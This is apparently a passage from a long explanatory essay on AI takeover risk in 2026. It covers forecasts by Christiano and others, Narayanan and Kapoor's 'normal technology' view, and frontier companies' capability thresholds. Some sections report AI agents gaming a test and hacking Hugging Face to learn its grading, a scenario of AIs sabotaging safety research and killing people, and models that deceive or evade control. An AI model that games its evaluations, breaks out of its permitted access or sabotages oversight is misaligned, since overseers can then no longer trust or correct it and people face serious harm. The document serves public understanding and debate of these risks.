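5. The agents can overpower governments. They could hack, manipulate people, invent weapons and take over robots and infrastructure. To shut them down, many people would have to agree to do it, and the agents could disrupt the effort. Any country that gave up its AI systems would also be at a disadvantage against countries that kept theirs.

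Christiano gives even odds of a takeover only if people take the fastest and easiest path, which he doesn't expect. But he thinks the risk remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He also gives about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government, will exist within a year if development does not slow. He told Patel that his estimate of about 10% for a takeover in that year would be significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead.

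If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving, then a takeover risk above 10% implies that superintelligence would lead to a takeover more than 30% of the time. That fits his view that no single current approach to controlling superintelligence has better than even odds of working.

These numbers have risen quickly. In 2023 Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was a 15% chance that AI able to build a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star) would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). His one-year figure more than doubled in two months, during which AI made striking advances in mathematics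 and computer science and METR published its study of Anthropic. He says that no quantitative model or comparable past event supports these figures: "Any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion."

### Why today's models can be safe and the total still high

Because the total risk is a sum over capability levels, someone can use current AI every day without worry and still see a high risk of disaster. Suppose that superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, that its arrival would bring a 45% chance of takeover, and that a year without it carries a 0.1% risk. The 45% and the 0.1% are invented for illustration. The total risk is then about 15%, and over 99% of it comes from models that do not exist yet. Making today's models ten times safer would lower the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

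Evan Hubinger holds a view of this kind, putting the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he considers current models low-risk. His job is to make Anthropic's models act in line with human values, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), so he has seen more of their behaviour than most people.

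Good behaviour by today's models therefore reassures these pessimists very little. They expect rapid AI-led research to make models harder to align with human wishes and any failure more damaging. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Ege Erdil debated this point in late November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) describes one of their main disagreements as how well future AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice.

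Pessimists have a reason to discount the safe use of AI so far, since a weak system gains nothing by trying to seize power it could not hold. But this reasoning also means that years of safe use would barely count against their view, so it is hard to test before dangerous models arrive.

### Which steps people have observed

Researchers have seen AI begin to automate AI research, but not fully automate it. METR's study found that AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic. Christiano also cites a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. According to his figures, reported by Infobae, AI systems did under 2% of the jobs acceptably a year ago and now do around 40%. He says AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He concedes that machine learning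 is messier and that its experiments need a lot of computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention.

The claim that AI research will soon be fully automated is an extrapolation from these trends. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* reports that OpenAI predicted AI capable of this within 18 months, while Christiano's own estimate ranged from several months to several years. Whether progress would then keep accelerating up to superintelligence is less certain still. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the study as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner but only moderate evidence for this later acceleration, because a shortage of computing power could still hold progress back. Christiano puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from a half two months earlier, but has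 little confidence in the data behind his estimate.

The figure of billions of agents is also an extrapolation. Christiano accepts that the current pace can't last indefinitely but sees no evidence that it will slow within four years. The trend has depended on huge increases in spending and computing power, which Mother Jones notes may not continue.

Cheating by models to get higher scores is well documented, most dramatically in the OpenAI incident of July 2026. Christiano likens that incident to an attempted takeover, but says the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The claim that more capable agents would go that far is theoretical.

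Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks many people stop agreeing with Christiano at this point. Mowshowitz shares the worry but lists several ways a similar incident with a much stronger model could end well. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, it might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice while they could still undo the damage. Christiano's argument requires most of these to fail at least once across a great many agents and chances. A single case where an agent stops after getting its reward would therefore be little evidence about other cases.

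The claim that AI could overpower governments has the least direct evidence. AI agents have already carried out complex cyberattacks on businesses and governments, but nobody has seen AI systems hold territory, run an economy or survive a determined attempt to shut them down. Christiano argues that even a system that had learned only inside a data centre could outcompete people in the physical world, partly because it would learn quickly from experience. That may be right, but it is a prediction about a kind of system nobody has built.

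### Why pausing late could fail

Many people who accept some of this argument would like companies to keep developing AI, watch for clear signs of danger, and pause when they see them. Christiano thinks weak security could ruin this plan.

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers. A thief could also take the research methods and train a similar model. Even without theft, the US lead over China is small. Rodriguez reports in *China's AI runs on American chips* that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, even though the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. An American company could therefore pause for about six months before Chinese rivals caught up, but it would lose that time if they stole the model on the day it paused.

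Christiano wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress now, until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Theft would do less harm today, because no current model could overthrow a government. Once companies build superintelligence, theft would put it in the hands of people who might take fewer precautions, and each side would have a reason to race.

Mowshowitz agrees about theft and doubts that any company could protect a model from a foreign government once it runs on several cloud services and a large share of the world's AI chips. A model kept inside the company would be easier to protect. But he thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up by ordinary means during a pause. If he is right, most of the case against pausing late rests on theft, and good security would make a late pause much more workable.

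The AI Futures Project told a similar story in *AI 2027*. Filan interviewed Lifland, one of the scenario's main writers, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the scenario, China steals the leading American company's model weights early in 2027, which leaves China only a few months behind. When signs appear that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives has to choose between racing on and slowing down, and the scenario has an ending for each choice. In the hopeful one, a slowdown of a few months is enough, but Lifland says the group tried for a while to write a good ending that needed less luck and could not make one realistic.

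In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) now argues that even a well-timed pause by American companies would be too short, because getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. A slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports slowing the pace but considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

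Outsiders can check Christiano's premise about security because it is a judgement about present defences, but how companies and governments would behave with a stolen superintelligence is a matter of theory.

### How far the pessimists differ

People who share Christiano's general outlook disagree about how soon trouble will come and what would count as trouble. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among the most pessimistic. He told Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will most likely die. He gives no date for this.

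| Who | Event | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover within a year | About 10%, more at full speed | Patel |
| Ajeya Cotra, METR | Extreme superintelligence | Some evidence "naively implies" it within a year | Mother Jones |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Humanity no longer in control | "Very worried" about the next 3 to 12 months | Mowshowitz |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Above 50% | Patel |
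| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Not far under 50% | Mowshowitz |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction within a decade | Above 10% | L.A. Times |

Only Christiano and Hubinger give a probability of catastrophe. Kokotajlo's and Mowshowitz's figures are about capability, so they belong in the first factor of each term in the sum. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's own median for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 before METR's study came out and is now 2027.

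Mowshowitz thinks some of his colleagues have shifted their forecasts too far. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He calls it a realistic possibility, "although unlikely", that humanity loses control of its future in 2027. He argues that a plan that works only if everything happens in 2027 is as bad as one that assumes there is plenty of time.

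Part of the disagreement is about what losing control means. When Lifland wrote that humanity "might no longer be in control of our future", several readers asked what he meant. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for something milder, such as a gradual loss of influence. Christiano's definition of takeover is stricter than the milder sense because it requires AI systems that nobody can stop. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome, from a visible takeover and from everyone's death.

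In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the point of no return and the visible takeover are years apart. The committee decides to keep racing in 2027. By 2030 the AIs run almost everything, though people may still formally approve decisions, and later that year the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. A reader could date the loss of control to 2027 or 2030, depending on which event they count. The writers never claimed that such details were likely. Lifland recalls giving the AIs' particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

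### Whether the circle is too small

Critics say that a few people with the same assumptions produce most of these warnings. Mother Jones points out that the AI safety world is small (Cotra and Christiano are married) and that many of its premises remain hotly contested. Most of its members expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. Infobae cites Gizmodo's remark that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive.

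People also join the field because they are worried about AI, so a survey of them would find more worry than a survey of the public, whatever the true risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey of people who worked on AI safety and governance, whose median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%. Agreement within the group also counts for less because several members changed their forecasts after reading the same METR study. If that study is wrong, many of the November forecasts are wrong too.

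The pessimists and their sympathisers reply that the fear is common well outside the circle. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which the median researcher gave outcomes as bad as extinction a 5% to 10% chance and the average was between 15% and 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google over safety fears in 2023. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, formerly of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed with Amodei's call to slow the pace of AI development. People within the circle also disagree with one another, and answers in the survey of safety workers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

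Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, writes in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that people who fear AI improving itself have been right about a great deal so far and that nobody should dismiss them out of hand, even though he argues that this fear has become "unfocused, extreme, and dramatically oversimplified". Christiano says his most obvious forecasting mistake was to expect slower progress.

The wider survey supports the fear of extinction better than the early dates, since a respondent can give extinction a 10% chance and expect it to take fifty years. Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo, gives about a 20% chance that AI will beat any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He still agreed with Kokotajlo that a 20% chance is enough to require a serious plan.

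## The case that risk grows slowly even when capabilities grow fast

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with the pessimists that AI will keep getting more capable, probably indefinitely, but they deny that the danger rises at the same pace. They would estimate a low chance of catastrophe even at high capability levels, because they think people decide how much power a capable system gets and will have time to decide well.

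Narayanan and Kapoor state this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world while institutions adapted to them. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad people were researching them, but he expects AI's large effects, good and bad, to take decades. He and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome without giving probabilities, so a reader could accept their forecast and still give something much worse a one-in-ten chance.

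### From a method to its use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often lump together as "AI progress". A method is a general technique, such as the large language model. An application is a product built with it, such as a tool that drafts contracts. Adoption begins when people and firms start to use the product, and it spreads through the economy only as habits, workplaces and laws change. A method can improve in months, but most of its effects on society come only after people build applications and adopt them.

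Electricity is their main example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos were widespread but had little effect on productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing buildings. The gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and organising workers.

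Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old, partly because complex models fail in ways that testers miss. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

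The need for safety also slows the development of applications. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But this took over two decades because the cars had to be safe enough for real roads at every stage.

This is good evidence about the economy. The journalist Derek Thompson calls the essay one of the best and wisest pieces he has read on AI and accepts its account of slow change in the labour market, but he is much more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's risks. His position is consistent because the economic and safety arguments have different bases. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their economic argument rests on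 barriers to adoption, while their safety argument rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI systems.

### How long the gap might last

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, holds a middle view. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he estimates how long several later events would take, counting from the point when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Event, counted from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
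|---|---|---|---|
| AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No figure |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The second row is the adoption gap. Alexander starts with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, and a sufficiently capable AI could do much of its own installation, which once required a company computer department. His main reason for expecting a long gap is regulation, though he notes that it has delayed even Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years.

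Alexander's estimates support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but weaken their case on safety. His median is four years for superhuman AI and ten for adoption, so in most of the futures he imagines, AI overtakes the best humans before offices finish adopting human-level AI. But his median for the point of no return is also ten years, because he thinks AI would probably need either wide adoption or far more than genius-level ability to become unstoppable. He calls that estimate "hand-wavey".

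In January 2026, some people cited slow adoption as a reason to expect powerful AI later, but forecasters such as Lifland shortened their timelines again within the year. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, slow adoption was never good evidence about the pace of capabilities, since companies can be slow to adopt a model that is improving very quickly. They made the reverse point after the disappointing release of GPT-5, when many readers came round to their view. They said a weak model shouldn't make the view more convincing and a breakthrough shouldn't make it less so.

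That means new benchmark records don't count against their view, but it also makes the view hard to test with news about capabilities. Better tests are how quickly people adopt AI for work where errors are dangerous, and whether AI systems cause serious harm before anyone has adopted them.

### Why they expect people to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI systems from gaining power as they become more capable. They trust control (limits that people place around a system) more than alignment (changing the model itself so that it acts as people intend). Pessimists usually assume that a sufficiently capable AI will gain power whether people like it or not, so that safety depends on its goals.

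Many of the limits they propose come from ordinary engineering. A company can give an agent access only to the files and tools its task requires, make its actions reversible, and stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. It can audit a system before use and monitor it afterwards, sometimes with a simpler and more reliable AI watching a more capable one. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they think either the person would approve actions without really checking them or the company would lose out to a competitor that skipped the step.

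They expect companies to do most of this out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Among makers of self-driving cars, Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, while Uber, which was notorious for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media companies faced few consequences for neglecting safety, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although rivalry between states is one of the strongest pressures to use AI without enough control.

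Adoption also filters out unsafe systems. No one would give a more important job to a robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them quickly. The filter fails if a system behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models already deceive people to some degree, but they treat this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to improve detection as well as deception.

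"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the risk to be zero. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements showed that it would miss. But research might also show that the risk from misalignment is large, so the label is a better reason to do the research than to assume the answer will be reassuring.

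They also doubt that AI will leave people who use AI tools far behind. They predicted that it would not meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks less likely to hold now that the best AI systems have nearly matched professional forecasters in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest. That year's results in mathematics fit less well with their claim that AI can far exceed human performance in only a few kinds of intellectual work.

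### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they call nonproliferation. These include requiring licences to build AI and banning open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The two authors prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) argues that restrictions on AI would be harder to maintain than controls on nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Governments would therefore have to keep tightening restrictions to keep them effective, and a single breakthrough that made training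 cheaper could defeat the restrictions all at once. Concentrating AI in a few companies also means that a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite software security as a precedent. For years, automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone can download these tools, including attackers, but defenders have used them to fix their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier shifts of this kind were painful, and that fifteen-year-olds once brought down major shopping sites. They expect AI to put hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk. Their remedies include paying people to report flaws in such systems and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Both would help against attacks with or without AI.

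Some of the measures they recommend would be dangerous if their view of AI is wrong. Encouraging open models spreads power and helps defenders, but it would make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. They acknowledge this conflict and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience so far.

If attackers will get a new capability within months anyway, a short delay is useful only if defenders use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. They therefore disagree with people who want a slowdown partly about whether governments would use the time well, and they consider governments' record poor.

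### Agents that never leave the company

The limits on adoption don't apply to an agent that is still inside the company that made it. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor state the core of their thesis: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." But during the OpenAI incident of July 2026, hundreds of agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. The agents did this harm before OpenAI had released them to anyone.

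This is the most serious problem for the slow-risk view. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded a similar point about misuse in May, when they wrote that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. AI companies also adopt their own technology unusually fast. In July, Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers that their field was the first to face the question of how to adapt to AI.

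They replied in September in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking.

But they kept the framework. They argue that known control methods, which OpenAI had not used, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. More capable agents will need better methods, and they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies invest in it. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how companies organise safety work, which they see as a way to slow frontier AI development. An escaped agent would still face defences outside the company, and they give this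 as another reason to strengthen those defences now.

Their other reply is that danger grows continuously. The agents' misconduct became public and drew a fierce reaction while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. People may therefore get warnings in time to act on them. However, the known incidents can't show how many others went unnoticed, or whether stronger agents would be as clumsy.

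The reply is reasonable, but it is much less reassuring than the original argument, because slow adoption protects people even when companies are careless, while control protects them only when companies use it. In July, the best-known AI company in the world did not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is still unclear whether public anger will change how companies behave, and they treat the answer as a test of their framework. Narayanan was still making the case in October on Klein's podcast, in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (Klein, 2026).

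### Weak and strong recursion

The other event that could break the argument is recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system, where a better design can't remove them. An AI that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, was more guarded, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a follow-up essay from August 2026 titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

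Dean Ball thinks people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean two very different things. In Hyperdimensional, he defines weak recursion as a technology being a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

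Ball reads METR's study of Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR found the speed-up on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers usually specify those tasks, working towards goals set by human managers.

He still shares several of the pessimists' concerns. He thinks handing AI companies over to AI, with little or no practical human oversight, would be a bad idea, and he supports laws worldwide to prevent it. He also thinks weak recursion alone could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has seen, and could significantly raise the danger from AI in cryptography, biomedicine and chemistry. He has supported independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, public reports of incidents, and audits. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because every leading company's safety plan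 depends on AI to monitor agents and do safety research.

Ball's employer, OpenAI, would lose a lot from such a ban, though he says the post reflects only his own views. Whatever his motives, the distinction is useful because outsiders can use it to know what to look for, which is how much of the research agenda people still set. But the boundary may be hard for them to see. If managers choose broader and broader goals and AI fills in more of the details, weak recursion could become strong without any single decision to allow it.

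Naam, a futurist and novelist, expects extremely rapid AI progress but no sudden explosion into superintelligence, because he calculates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he adds that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest.

### What delay would cost

People who expect the danger to grow slowly have more reason to consider the benefits a slowdown would sacrifice. Ball objects to bans because the skills that make AI dangerous in biology are the same ones that would make it useful in medicine. The Forecasting Research Institute quantified some of the benefits in Wave 10 of its expert panel, again assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030.

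Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. US life expectancy is 79 years today, and the forecasts for 2100 are 85 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. With rapid progress, advanced economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The panel expects much smaller gains for developing economies and almost none in life satisfaction.

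The disease figures can be roughly compared with the same panel's estimates of catastrophe. If the gap in deaths grows steadily from zero in 2030 to about 1.1 million a year in 2050, rapid progress would save around 11 million lives over the two decades. The median expert also thinks rapid progress raises the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 from 1% to 5%. A tenth of humanity is over 800 million people, so the extra four percentage points amount to more than 32 million expected deaths.

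On these figures the danger outweighs the benefit, but the comparison covers only three diseases. Including cancer and heart disease, which kill many more people, could reverse the result. Using optimists' lower estimate of the danger could also reverse it.

The adoption argument also applies to AI's benefits. Many of the panel's forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would reduce deaths from the three diseases much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. If they are right, slowing the development of new models for a year or two while clinics learned to use the existing ones would lead to fewer deaths than the gap between the two scenarios implies. Optimists who think delay would be very harmful have to assume that new models would benefit patients quickly, which is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how technology spreads.

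## The case for judging risk as models reach set capability thresholds

The leading AI companies have written safety policies that don't require estimating the probability of catastrophe. A company names the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has one of them. The level of ability at which those safeguards are required is called a capability threshold.

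Estimating total risk by summing over capability levels requires a forecast of how likely each level is. A threshold policy doesn't need that forecast. It is meant to reduce the danger at a level by the time a model gets there. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2060 can accept the same rule, because the rule contains no date. It works only if the company notices when a model reaches the threshold and has the safeguards ready by then.

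Judging risk at capability thresholds avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody has a validated way to estimate existential risk from AI, but someone still has to judge how much risk is acceptable. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, make this point in Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their template policy borrows from aviation and nuclear power. The company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then chooses measurable warning levels, pairs each with a required level of protection, and stops work if it can't provide that protection. A company that skips the first step still accepts some amount of risk, but outsiders can't see how much or object to it.

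Twelve companies published policies after a 2024 summit on AI in Seoul, and Stelling and colleagues graded the policies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and all twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. A company that adopted the best practice among its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%. The standard is hard for a young industry to meet, and the grades cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

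### Where the companies draw the lines

The table summarises the thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, on the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and on the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
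|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons; or replaces the rare experts needed to design new ones | No threshold | Could replace all the company's researchers; or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI, "High" | Helps novices make known weapons | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws | Like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
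| OpenAI, "Critical" | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a weapon without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Gives enough help with major attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Speeds up AI progress well beyond historical rates; or fully automates any AI research team at Google at similar cost |

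Anthropic has another threshold for AI systems that could plausibly sabotage the company's work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or interfere with the evidence about their safety.

Words like "significantly" and "severe" leave a lot to the company's judgement, which is one of SaferAI's main complaints. Anthropic is most precise about new biological weapons, which it defines as weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The team it has in mind has millions of dollars and members with recent PhDs, and without AI would need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to make such a weapon.

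The companies also set their thresholds at different levels. OpenAI's critical threshold for research requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's requires double an earlier pace, so a developer could be well past Anthropic's threshold but far short of OpenAI's.

It is odd that Anthropic has no cyber threshold, because its Mythos models are the best-known case of a developer holding AI back. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes research on AI risk, Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic offers the newest version only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. A company can therefore restrict a model without having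 a threshold that requires it.

### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows best how such a line works in practice, because Anthropic now says it has reached it. The company set two ways to meet the threshold. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

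- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, so that progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Each year's gains multiply the last year's. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so a normal year brings a 3 × 3 = 9-fold improvement, and two normal years bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement. If computing power still tripled, algorithms would have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in a single year to double the rate, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate.

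Making researchers twice as productive isn't enough to double a company's overall pace. Anthropic staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR estimates that the company's overall pace has only about doubled.

If Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to complete ambitious security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers and to log all important AI development work, with AI checking the logs for threats. It also plans to test its models' behavior systematically and have outsiders review its risk reports. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole. Every developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that no outsider, even a top state, and no insider, including the chief executive,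 could misuse or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet these wider recommendations alone.

### From below the line to over it

In early 2026, Anthropic's policy still had a lower threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said in its log of policy changes that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold. But the company admitted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out a crossing with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it liked. Although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

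Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It also published a risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence didn't support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, coarse questions and a poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

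METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Its more lasting criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, but said that fully autonomous self-improvement was "not there yet". Anthropic's August risk report said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, which would be below the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's private figures, calculated a factor of 1.97.

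So the August statement was barely true. METR considers speed-ups from 1.3 to 3 plausible, so nobody could say with confidence whether the company was above or below 2. According to Scripps News, METR also said publicly that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's position changed quickly in November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a filing on 2 November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had not designated any current model as having crossed the threshold, according to Hunt (2026, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*).

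METR published its study three days later. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the study with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

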